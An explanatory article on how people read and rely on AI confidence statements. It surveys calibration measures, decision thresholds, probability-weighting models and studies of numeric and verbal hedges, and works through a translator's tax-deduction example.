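# How people act on AI confidence statements: models of bounded rationality and reliance

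## From a confidence statement to a decision

An AI confidence statement is a number, such as 90%, or a phrase, such as "fairly sure", that an AI system gives with an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Language models give one when a user or developer asks for it, and many decision-support tools show one beside each recommendation. The reader then has to act on the answer, set it aside or check it. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction study that response, often with models that use the stated confidence to calculate the probability that a person follows the answer. Most of these models assume some form of bounded rationality, meaning that people choose with limited attention, computation and information, and so do not always take the best option.

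A self-employed translator is filling in her tax return and asks an AI assistant whether she can deduct the cost of a course. The assistant says yes, with 90% confidence. If she claims the deduction and the answer is right, she saves some tax. If the answer is wrong, she has to pay the tax back plus a penalty. If she doesn't claim it, her tax stays the same.

### Confidence, accuracy and reliance

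The 90% is the stated confidence (c). The translator wants to know the true accuracy (p), which is the share of the assistant's 90% answers that are right. An assistant is calibrated when c and p agree at every level, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it states at 80% are right. Only 70% of the answers her assistant states at 90% are right, so it is overconfident by 20 points.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions, set out the usual measures. The calibration gap is the average of stated confidence minus outcome,

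$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A positive gap means overconfidence. For the translator's assistant, at the 90% level, G = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Since overconfidence at high levels can cancel underconfidence at low ones, researchers also report the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the size of the gap in each bin, whatever its sign. The Brier score squares each difference before averaging, and lower is better. An assistant that states 90% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Had it stated 70% for the same answers it would have scored 0.21, and no other single figure does better than that, so the score rewards honest reporting.

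A gap of 20 points is large but plausible. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a single-author audit from a company, tested models on reading values off charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. A user cannot see that difference from the stated confidence alone. The gap was far wider on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted 100 open conjectures. Its stated chance of success averaged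 62%, but the observed rate was 10%. Still, the model more often than not gave higher figures to the problems it went on to solve, so a reader who discounted the figures heavily could have learned something from them.

When the translator reads the 90%, she forms her own estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. This estimate is the perceived accuracy (v), and it may differ from both c and p. She then decides whether to act on the AI's answer. Acting on it is called reliance, which is measured as the probability that she follows the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. People may have to use a system they distrust, so questionnaire ratings of trust are a poor substitute for counting how often users follow its answers.

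Over-reliance has two meanings in this literature. In the everyday sense, a user over-relies when she follows the AI and it is wrong, and under-relies when she rejects it and it is right. These cases are easy to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review use a definition that counts a person as over-relying when she agrees with a wrong AI, even if she would have made the same mistake alone. Another ten exclude such cases because the advice changed nothing. Also, a user who follows a source that is right 95% of the time, for modest stakes, will sometimes be wrong without having made an error of judgement. The second meaning avoids this problem by comparing the user with a rational benchmark, so that she over-relies if she follows the AI more often than the benchmark would. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues,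 2024) develops this idea into a full measure.

Discrimination is a user's ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Users who rely on the AI equally often can differ in discrimination. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 90%, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong, and two users each accept 70 of them. One user picks at random and accepts about 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones. The other knows some tax law and accepts 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Psychologists describe this difference with the hit rate, which is the share of right answers a user accepts (70% for the random picker and 90% for the informed user), and the false alarm rate, which is the share of wrong answers a user accepts (70% and 23%).

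### The steps in between

Guo and colleagues describe a person who consults the AI, infers how likely it is to be right, and then decides whether to follow it. Adding the person's own opinion and the effect of experience gives a chain of five steps:

1. The assistant states a confidence c along with its answer.
2. The user turns c into a perceived accuracy v.
3. She combines v with her own view of the question.
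4. She accepts the answer, declines it or checks it.
5. She finds out, sometimes, whether the answer was right, and reads the next statement differently.

Failures at different steps look alike from the outside. If the translator claims a deduction that the law does not allow, she may have taken the 90% at face value, already believed that courses are deductible, or had doubts but clicked through anyway late at night. A better-calibrated assistant would help in the first case but do little in the last. This is the main reason to model each step separately instead of only correlating stated confidence with acceptance.

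There is some direct evidence that the user's own view matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). The study had 27 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Keeping the first answer is not necessarily a mistake, since someone who knows the subject has good reason to do so.

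Quick feedback can greatly change how people act on an AI's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge, over 50 rounds, whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence and the result of each round. Participants who faced an overconfident AI endorsed 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. The translator can't count on such quick feedback, because a tax office may take a year to object to a deduction and may never look at it.

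### When accepting pays

The benchmark needs payoffs. Let a right accepted answer gain 1, let a wrong accepted answer lose β (the loss ratio), and let declining yield 0. For the translator, 1 might stand for €100 of tax saved, and β = 3 for a net loss of €300 when the claim fails. An answer that is right with probability p then brings, on average,

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot\beta = (1+\beta)\,p - \beta$$

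which is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

With β = 1 the threshold is 50%. With β = 3 it is 75%, and with β = 9 it is 90%.

A translator who knew her assistant's record would therefore decline its 90% answers, since accepting one yields 4 × 0.7 − 3 = −0.2 on average. A translator who takes the 90% at face value expects 4 × 0.9 − 3 = +0.6 and accepts. Over a hundred such answers, she expects to gain €6,000 but loses €2,000, because the 70 right answers bring in €7,000 and the 30 wrong ones cost €9,000.

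The advice to decline depends on β, on the value of declining, and on what the user knows beyond the stated confidence. If β is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, accepting every one of these answers yields a net gain despite the overconfidence. If the translator had another use for her claim worth 0.2, accepting would have to yield more than 0.2 instead of more than 0, and the threshold would rise to 80%. Declining every answer is the best policy only for a user who has just the stated confidence to go on and so cannot tell the answers apart. The informed user who accepted 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones gains 63 − 21 = 42 units from the same assistant, while the random picker loses 14.

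*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same threshold for the model's decision to answer. It proposes that tests instruct a model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). Setting β = t/(1−t) and solving for t gives the earlier threshold, β/(1+β). (For t = 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Given its own accuracy and the user's loss ratio, an assistant could in principle withhold the answers she should not rely on. But the paper describes a penalty matched to real harm as impractical, because it varies with the problem, the application and the users.

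### Why people depart from the benchmark

The threshold specifies what a user should do, given p and β, but it is a poor description of what users actually do. The general criticism is much older than AI assistants. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon set out the rule of maximising expected value, of which the threshold is one instance, and noted that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he traced the idea to fieldwork in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where two city agencies kept quarrelling over how to split the playground budget between maintenance and supervision. According to his economics textbooks, the managers should have balanced the marginal return on one against that on the other, but they could not because nobody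 had any way to measure those returns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates the term to Simon's work of 1957. Simon proposed replacing maximising with satisficing, in which a person decides what counts as good enough and stops searching at the first option that meets that level. A user who accepts anything stated at 80% or more is doing something similar. This rule requires no calculation and works tolerably with a calibrated assistant, but it loses money with the translator's assistant.

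As in the Milwaukee case, she has no measurement of p. To get one, she would have to record whether each answer stated at 90% was correct. If the true accuracy were 70%, around 20 answers would show that it is not 90% (taking two standard errors as the test), but she would need about 340 to show that it is below 75%, which is what her decision depends on. Hardly anyone keeps such a record. People may not give the stated figure much weight either. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that the AI's confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of the explanation substantially changed the effect of that confidence.

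Choice is also noisy. The same person may accept an answer at 80% on Monday and decline a similar one on Tuesday, but the benchmark does not allow for this because it switches from never accepting to always accepting at 75%. Some errors are also worse than others. With β = 3, accepting an answer that is right 74% of the time loses 0.04 on average, while accepting one that is right half the time loses 1. Quantal response models account for both the noise and the size of the errors by letting the probability of a choice rise smoothly with its expected payoff.

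Finally, people base their decisions on v rather than on p, which the benchmark uses. Li and Steyvers estimated that their participants, before any feedback, took a stated 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. They inferred this average by fitting a model to people's judgements, because the experiment did not ask for it directly, and individuals differed widely. At a loss ratio of 3, this misreading is harmless because 50% and 65% are both below the threshold. But on the same average estimates, people read a stated 70% as roughly 77%, which is above the threshold, so a user would accept answers from a perfectly calibrated assistant that she should decline.

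## How people read a confidence given as a number

To predict what the translator does with a stated 90%, we need a rule for turning c into v. The simplest rule is v = c, meaning that she takes the number at face value. Researchers who doubt this have mostly borrowed their rules from older work on lotteries and perception, which found that people distort probabilities in fairly regular ways. Two of these rules, a straight line in log-odds and the weighting function of prospect theory, recur in work on AI advice.

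### A straight line in log-odds

Percentages are awkward to shift. Adding 15 points to a stated 50% gives 65%, but adding them to 90% gives 105%. Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), have no such ceiling. They are 0 at 50%, about 0.85 at 70%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and they take the same values with a minus sign at 30%, 10% and 1%. The linear-in-log-odds function assumes that perceived accuracy is a straight line on this scale:

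$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Taking exponentials on both sides turns it into a statement about odds:

$$\frac{v}{1-v} = e^{b}\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{w}$$

With b = 0 and w = 1, the user takes every number at face value. Baseline trust (b) multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever number the AI states, so it raises or lowers all of the user's readings. If b = 0.6 and w stays at 1, the odds are multiplied by 1.82, and the user reads 50% as 65% and 90% as 94%. Confidence sensitivity (w) determines how much the user's reading changes when the stated number changes. If w = 0.69 and b stays at 0, the user reads every number as closer to 50% than it is, so 90% becomes 82% and 10% becomes 18%. If w = 0, the user ignores the number. If w is above 1, the user exaggerates it, and if w is below 0, the user takes high confidence as a bad sign.

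*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) uses the function to model how people respond to algorithmic recommendations. It credits the function to Gonzalez and Wu (1999) and illustrates the slope with two examples. A child may sort all chances into "certainly will not", "certainly will" and "maybe", so changes within the middle of the range make little difference to her. Experts betting in their own field respond almost evenly to changes over most of the range.

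Some researchers write the same line with a crossover point instead of an intercept. In *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, a study of how people choose between uncertain rewards, this point is P₀, the probability that a person perceives without distortion. The intercept b equals (1 − w)·ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)). When w is below 1, people overestimate probabilities below P₀ and underestimate those above it.

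Li and Steyvers fitted the line to their participants' judgements and estimated average starting values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. For a stated 90%, the log-odds of perceived accuracy are then 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is 89%. The same calculation gives the earlier readings of 77% for a stated 70% and 65% for a stated 50%. The crossover point is 87%, so this average reader takes nearly all the figures an assistant is likely to state as higher than stated, and the highest figures as slightly lower.

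The translator reads 90% as 89%, so she expects to gain 0.57 by claiming the deduction, instead of the 0.60 she would expect at face value. She still accepts the losing answer. With a perfectly calibrated assistant, she would start accepting answers at a stated 67% instead of 75%.

The same function can describe the AI, as a line from stated confidence to true accuracy. A user reads the AI correctly when her line matches the AI's. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the function this way to people's own judgements. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. In one of the three groups, the average line from stated probability to actual frequency initially had a slope of 0.29 and an intercept of 0.13. At those values, cells that a novice called 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous about 68%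 of the time, which is close to the record of the translator's assistant.

A user cannot determine the assistant's line from a single point. Suppose a user has learned that the assistant is right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence. The user could correct for this by keeping the slope w at 1 and lowering the intercept b to −1.35, or by keeping b at 0 and lowering w to 0.39. Both corrections turn 90% into 70%, but at a stated 60% the first gives 28% and the second gives 54%. The user can tell which is more accurate only from the assistant's record at other confidence levels.

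### How far to trust the fitted values

The estimates of b and w may reflect choice noise as well as belief, because they come from answers of "correct" or "wrong". The model assumes that someone who thinks the AI is 89% likely to be right answers "correct" 89% of the time. But the experiment paid a bonus for each right judgement, so that person would have earned most by always answering "correct". A participant who fully believes a stated 90%, but presses a button at random on 22 of every 100 rounds at that level, would also answer "correct" about 89% of the time. The model would then put her belief at 89% instead of 90%.

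The spread between people raises the same suspicion. The standard deviation is 0.56 for baseline trust and 1.8 for confidence sensitivity, w. If w follows a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about a third of people start out with a negative w, meaning they take higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy. It is hard to believe that so many people think this about a machine they have just started using. More likely, people make too few judgements before feedback starts to change their minds for w to be estimated reliably.

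Even for average sensitivity, the model's first-round estimates range from 0.45 to 0.65 across the experiment's four groups. With b at 0.60, this means the average reader would treat a stated 90% as between 83% and 88%. The figures of 65%, 77% and 89% are therefore useful as a worked example and a first guess, but a designer should not build them into a product.

### The weighting curve of prospect theory

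Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain choices between gambles, has its own function for probabilities. Applied to a stated confidence, its standard form is

$$\pi(c) = \frac{c^{\gamma}}{\left(c^{\gamma} + (1-c)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

At γ = 1 the curve is the diagonal. As γ falls, the curve bends into an inverse S, steep near 0 and 1 and flat in the middle, so people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. When γ is below about 0.28, the formula breaks down because the curve no longer rises throughout. γ alone sets both the bend and the crossover point, whereas in the log-odds line they can vary separately. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function* (1998), notes that the crossover lies below 50%, which further reduces the weight of uncertain outcomes compared with certain ones.

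A common explanation for the shape is that people judge probabilities by their distance from a few reference points, such as certainty. A rise from 99% to 100% makes a likely event certain, but people would hardly notice a rise from 60% to 61%.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, apply this curve to AI predictions with γ = 0.71, a value that an earlier survey had fitted for respondents in the United States. Beside the average line of Li and Steyvers, it gives these readings:

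| Stated confidence | Log-odds line (b = 0.60, w = 0.69) | Weighting curve (γ = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 17% |
| 30% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 65% | 46% |
| 70% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 89% | 79% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% |

The columns differ most in the middle. At a loss ratio of 3, a translator would accept a 70% answer under the first column but decline it under the second. Yet the two curves have nearly the same shape. Converted to log-odds, the weighting curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 0.67 and an intercept of −0.15. The slopes agree, perhaps by luck, since Li and Steyvers could estimate theirs only loosely. The difference is almost entirely in baseline trust, which was higher in the AI experiment than in the gambling curve. Part of that extra trust may be a habit of answering "correct" when in doubt.

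The two functions also describe different things. The log-odds line, as Li and Steyvers use it, describes a belief about how often the AI is right, while a prospect-theory weight describes how much a possible outcome counts in a choice. Someone can know that a lottery ticket wins one time in a hundred and still pay for it as though it won five times in a hundred. Treating π(c) as the translator's perceived accuracy is therefore an extra assumption, which Nizri and colleagues make when they describe the curve as a map from reported to perceived probabilities.

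### Correcting the display for the reader

If people shrink high probabilities, a system could show higher ones to compensate. In an example from Nizri and colleagues, people take a reported 90% to mean 80%, so the system should report 90% for them to believe 80%. Nizri and colleagues calculate the number to display by passing each calibrated probability through an approximate inverse of the weighting curve.

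Two tasks tested the idea with workers recruited online, each of whom saw 20 cases. In the rain task, people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a forecast probability of rain, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the loan task, they played a loan officer. They read the details of a loan, rated how likely they were to approve it, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. After each case in both tasks, they learned what had happened and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

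The predictions came from a neural network trained on Australian weather records or on past loans. Different people saw them in one of five forms, with 30 people per form in the rain task and 35 in the loan task:

- the network's own output, uncalibrated
- the output after calibration against observed frequencies
- the calibrated output with the prospect-theory correction
- the uncalibrated output with the same correction
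- the corrected and calibrated numbers, but with outcomes drawn at random, so that the forecasts were worthless

Calibration alone barely changed the correlation between the prediction and what people said they would do. Compared with the raw output, the correlation was marginally higher in the rain task and slightly lower in the loan task. Calibration plus correction gave the highest correlation in both tasks. The difference from every other form was statistically significant, except for the corrected but uncalibrated output in the loan task. Reported trust was lowest for the form with random outcomes and did not differ significantly among the other four. This fits the earlier point that questionnaires about trust are a poor guide to reliance.

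The weak effect of calibration is less surprising given how little there was to correct. The raw network had an expected calibration error of about 9 points for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration brought both below 1. The translator's assistant is off by 20 points at the confidence level that matters to her. An experiment with an error that large could well have had a different result.

### Does a higher correlation mean a better reading?

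Nizri and colleagues infer that the correction aligns people's decisions with the model's predictions. But the correction also widens the spread of the numbers, and a correlation tends to rise when one of the two quantities varies more and the noise in the other stays the same. Under their formula, calibrated probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% appear on screen as about 5%, 26%, 56%, 85% and 100%. The formula is an approximation that slightly exceeds 100% for inputs above about 91%, so such predictions presumably appeared as 100%.

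Suppose the five probabilities are equally common, and a user's ratings correlate at 0.60 with the uncorrected display. If she responds to each displayed point exactly as before, with the same amount of noise, her ratings correlate at 0.69 with the corrected display. The correlation rises because the system has spread its numbers out, even though she reads them no better than before.

The form with random outcomes was meant to rule out this kind of explanation. It used the same sort of numbers and produced a significantly lower correlation, so Nizri and colleagues conclude that the numbers alone cannot account for the result. But people in that group repeatedly saw the forecasts fail, which gave them good reason to ignore them. Their behaviour shows that a wide spread is not enough to make people rely on worthless forecasts. It does not show how much of the gap between the corrected and uncorrected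 forms came from spread when the forecasts were good. The loan task gives better evidence that spread is not the whole explanation, because the correction barely helped there when applied to the uncalibrated output. A cleaner test would stretch the calibrated numbers to the same spread with a different formula and check whether the inverse of the weighting curve still did better.

The other difficulty is that a closer correlation need not mean better decisions. In the rain task nothing was at stake, so no rating was right or wrong. The loan task paid bonuses. An approval rated 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 if not, and a rating of 4 earned or lost 5. Ratings of 1 and 2 worked the same way for refusals. Suppose four loans have repayment chances of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. An officer who goes only by these chances earns most by rating the first two 1 and the last two 5,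 for an average of 6 cents per loan. A colleague who rates them 1, 2, 4 and 5 averages 5 cents, even though the colleague's ratings correlate perfectly with the chances and the officer's correlate at only 0.95. Bonuses broken down by form would have shown more about decisions, but Nizri and colleagues report only the overall mean, 31 cents.

The study also did not measure how its participants read the numbers. It took the value γ = 0.71 from the earlier survey and lists this as a limitation, because the correction helps only people whose reading follows the curve. Suppose the translator's assistant were recalibrated so that it gave an accurate 70% for its answer, and the correction then raised the displayed figure to 85%. If she read that figure as the curve predicts, she would treat it as about 73% and rightly decline. She would accept and lose if she took it at face value, or if she read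 it as 86%, as the line from Li and Steyvers predicts.

Displayed numbers can also change the person who reads them, which a one-way correction does not account for. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gave novices predictions from a classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only the predicted category. When later tested without the AI, the first group made less extreme judgements than before, and its slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. The group shown well-calibrated probabilities did not become better calibrated. The study measured people's own judgements, so it does not show that they read the AI's confidence any better. But it gives reason to doubt that a system can fit a reader's curve once and keep using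 the same correction.

### Overall accuracy is a different number

A product page may give an assistant's accuracy as 85%. This is an average over all its answers, and it is easily confused with the confidence attached to a single answer. Two assistants can both be right 70% of the time overall while one states 70% for every answer and the other states 95% for half of them and 45% for the rest. If both are calibrated, the second is far more useful to the translator, because she can use its stated confidence to decide which answers to decline, which she can't do with the overall figure. In terms of the log-odds line, the overall figure would naturally affect her baseline trust, while her confidence sensitivity depends on whether she thinks the figures for individual answers are informative.

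People's trust in a model seems to depend more on its overall accuracy than on the confidence shown with each prediction. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which that confidence had minimal effect on trust, while the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed for themselves both had larger effects.

People can misjudge an AI's accuracy even after watching it work. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), participants watched a classifier label 30 sentences and make eight mistakes, an accuracy of 73%. When the mistakes were on sentences that were easy to classify, participants estimated its accuracy at 66%. When the mistakes were on difficult sentences, their estimates did not differ significantly from the actual accuracy. People apparently give more weight to errors that a human would have avoided. The translator might therefore lose trust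 in an assistant that gets simple arithmetic wrong, even if its record on tax law is good, and then discount every confidence figure it gives her.

### Whether one curve fits every setting

Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, found very similar patterns of distortion across tasks in decision-making, perception and movement. This similarity is the main reason for using the log-odds line with AI confidence, though the line's parameters are much less stable than its general shape.

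People differ in how they distort probabilities. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people estimated relative frequencies from a rapid series of displays. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite. The curve relating perceived to actual probability can also change shape within one person, from an inverse S when they choose between written gambles to an ordinary S when the odds depend on their own movements. Experimenters can shift both the slope and the intercept by altering the task, according to *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019), so neither is a fixed trait of the reader.

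Context may also create landmarks. *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020) argues that people measure probabilities against categories that arise from the decision at hand, and that there are more than three such categories. If a user's software colours everything above 80% green, 80% could become a landmark, so that 79% and 81% feel further apart than 85% and 87%. Wang, Lu and Yin modelled how people accept AI recommendations and obtained different weighting estimates when the stakes differed. A curve fitted to judgements of coloured dots for one-cent bonuses may therefore be a poor predictor of how people respond when they risk a tax penalty of several hundred euros.

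Researchers also dispute whether a fixed curve is the right kind of model. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) contrasts such curves with accounts that place the distortion in the way the mind encodes a probability. The most developed of these, the bounded log-odds model, cuts off log-odds at an upper and a lower limit, then adds random noise. If the upper limit were 3 (about 95%), for example, a stated 96% and a stated 99% would leave the same impression. The straight line predicts a clear difference between them, since their log-odds are 3.2 and 4.6. With that limit, users of a language model that states confidence in the high nineties for most of its answers couldn't perceive the differences between those statements, however well calibrated they were.

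## How people read confidence expressed in words

The translator may read words instead of a percentage, such as "I think you can deduct the course", "You can definitely deduct it" or simply "Yes, you can deduct it". She still forms a perceived accuracy v from each of these, but the log-odds line needs a stated number c, which they don't give. Researchers have therefore measured readers' responses directly. Some count how often people rely on an answer that opens with a given phrase, and others ask people how likely the answer is to be right.

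### Reliance on single phrases

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people in the United States to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about capital cities that few people can name. For each question, they saw only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Because they couldn't see the answer itself, they had to decide mostly from the phrase.

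Participants relied on confident phrases 89% of the time and on hedges, which express doubt, about 10% of the time. Reliance was 96% for "It's definitely", 68% for "It is likely it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 16% for "Maybe it's". Each participant counts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little. For example, reliance on "It's very likely it's" was 56%, lower than for the version without "very". Larger differences are probably real, and some are surprising. Participants relied on "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time but on "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time.

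These percentages show how often readers chose to rely on the AI, not how accurate they thought it was. Reliance could reach 96% even if every reader took "definitely" to mean 80%, as long as nearly all of them considered 80% good enough.

### Why a plain answer sounds confident

In the same experiment, people relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" 86% of the time, almost as often as on confident phrases. A likely reason is that people expect a speaker in doubt to express it, so they take the absence of a hedge as a sign of knowledge.

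Suppose the translator believes that her assistant is right 70% of the time, and that it hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, she expects 63 unhedged ones that are right and 6 that are wrong, so she gives an unhedged answer a 63/69, or 91%, chance of being right. She could reasonably judge a careful colleague's answers this way. But if the assistant never hedges, the absence of a hedge is not evidence that an answer is right. Only 70% of its unhedged answers are right, so her estimate is 21 points too high.

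Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models of 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, 284 multiple-choice questions. Without special instructions, only about 5% of the answers expressed confidence or doubt. When the prompts asked for reasoning or a degree of certainty, 20% of the answers contained a confident phrase and 14% a hedge. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. The phrases therefore carried some information, but far less than readers took from them.

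Training may be part of the cause. Developers tune models on people's preferences between answers, often using a second model, called a reward model, to score each answer. An open-source reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined gave average scores of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to confident phrases and −1.86 to hedges. A model trained towards such scores would learn to leave out hedges.

The 47% error rate among confident answers comes from 2023 models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was wrong in 11% of its English answers that used a strongly confident phrase. Much of the improvement probably came from better answers rather than better-chosen phrases, since GPT-4o got 81% of the English questions right overall. The smaller Llama 3.1 models, also from 2024, were wrong in 36%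 and 38% of such answers. *ConfidenceBench* found both underconfident and overconfident models in 2026, so a single rate of overconfidence can't describe all current models. However, it asked for confidence as numbers, so it didn't measure how often a current model is wrong when it writes "definitely".

### Confident phrases that turn out wrong

Zhou and colleagues also had people play 50 rounds with complete answers and immediate feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up earned nothing, so the loss ratio was 1 and the threshold was 50%. Each version of the game had 25 new participants. To exclude people who were not trying, they dropped the lowest-scoring fifth, which probably makes participants' performance look somewhat better than it was.

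In one version, which the study calls calibrated, every confident answer was right and every hedged one was wrong. Participants relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and nearly 1% after about 20 rounds. People can thus learn to use such phrases almost perfectly, at least when the phrases always separate right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary calibration doesn't require this separation, and people would presumably need longer to learn what "likely" means from an assistant whose "likely" answers are right 70% of the time.

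In the overconfident version, Marvin phrased five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, so only 66% of its confident answers in those rounds were right. Participants relied on 81% of its confident answers, including 73% of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues call this over-reliance, which is true in the everyday sense but not by the rational benchmark. Relying on an answer that is right 66% of the time gains 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up gains nothing, so a player who couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong should have relied on all of them. If a wrong answer had lost three points, just as the translator's loses three units, relying on these answers would have lost 0.36 points on average.

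A few confident errors seem to do more lasting damage than a few needless hedges. After round 20, Marvin's phrases matched its accuracy again, but participants who had seen the confident errors made the right choice in only 86% of the remaining rounds. Participants who had instead seen five correct answers given with hedges recovered to 98%.

Zhou and colleagues report that participants in the overconfident version also misread hedges, relying on 9% of hedged answers compared with 3% in the first experiment, although every hedged answer was wrong. The comparison is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives the first experiment's rate as 9.5%. If that figure is correct, the confident errors did not make people worse at reading hedges. They may only have kept people from learning, as the calibrated group did, not to rely on Marvin's hedged answers.

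### The same reader in two languages

Speakers of different languages hedge to different degrees. In Japanese, expressions like "I think" and "maybe" are so common that a reader may hardly notice them. Rathi and colleagues tested whether this changes how people rely on an AI. They recruited 45 bilinguals each for French, German and Japanese. Each person decided whether to rely on the AI for 30 trivia questions in that language and 30 in English. As in Marvin's first game, people saw only the beginning of the AI's answer.

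Relying on a confident phrase causes harm only when the answer is wrong. For each language, the researchers therefore multiplied how often people relied on strongly confident phrases by how often a model's strongly confident answers were wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o: strong answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
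| GPT-4o: product | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: strong answers that were wrong | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: product | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |

Reliance can offset overconfidence or add to it, as results for the larger Llama model show. The model's confident answers were wrong more often in French than in English, but reliance was lower, so the product of the two rates matched the English level. In Japanese, both rates were higher than in English, and their product rose to 42%.

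The French offset may have little to do with the language. The English figure of 66% averages all three bilingual groups, and the French group read confident phrases about the same way in both languages, so its members seem to have been more cautious in general. The Japanese result is stronger evidence that language matters, because the same participants relied on phrases of every strength more in Japanese than in English.

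The product also leaves out how often a model uses strong phrases. GPT-4o used them in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. In Japanese it hedged 59% of its answers, so at most 41% were strongly phrased. Out of every 100 answers, however phrased, people would rely on about 3 that are both wrong and strongly phrased in English, about 5 in German and at most 5 in Japanese. Frequent hedging therefore gives Japanese users some protection, but less than it could, because they also rely more on hedged answers that are wrong.

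### Length, detail and "I'm not sure"

A confidence phrase normally comes with an explanation, and people draw on the whole text when they judge an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured perceived accuracy. Its 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

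To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally never see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, so little of the information about likely errors in the internal probabilities reached them through the text.

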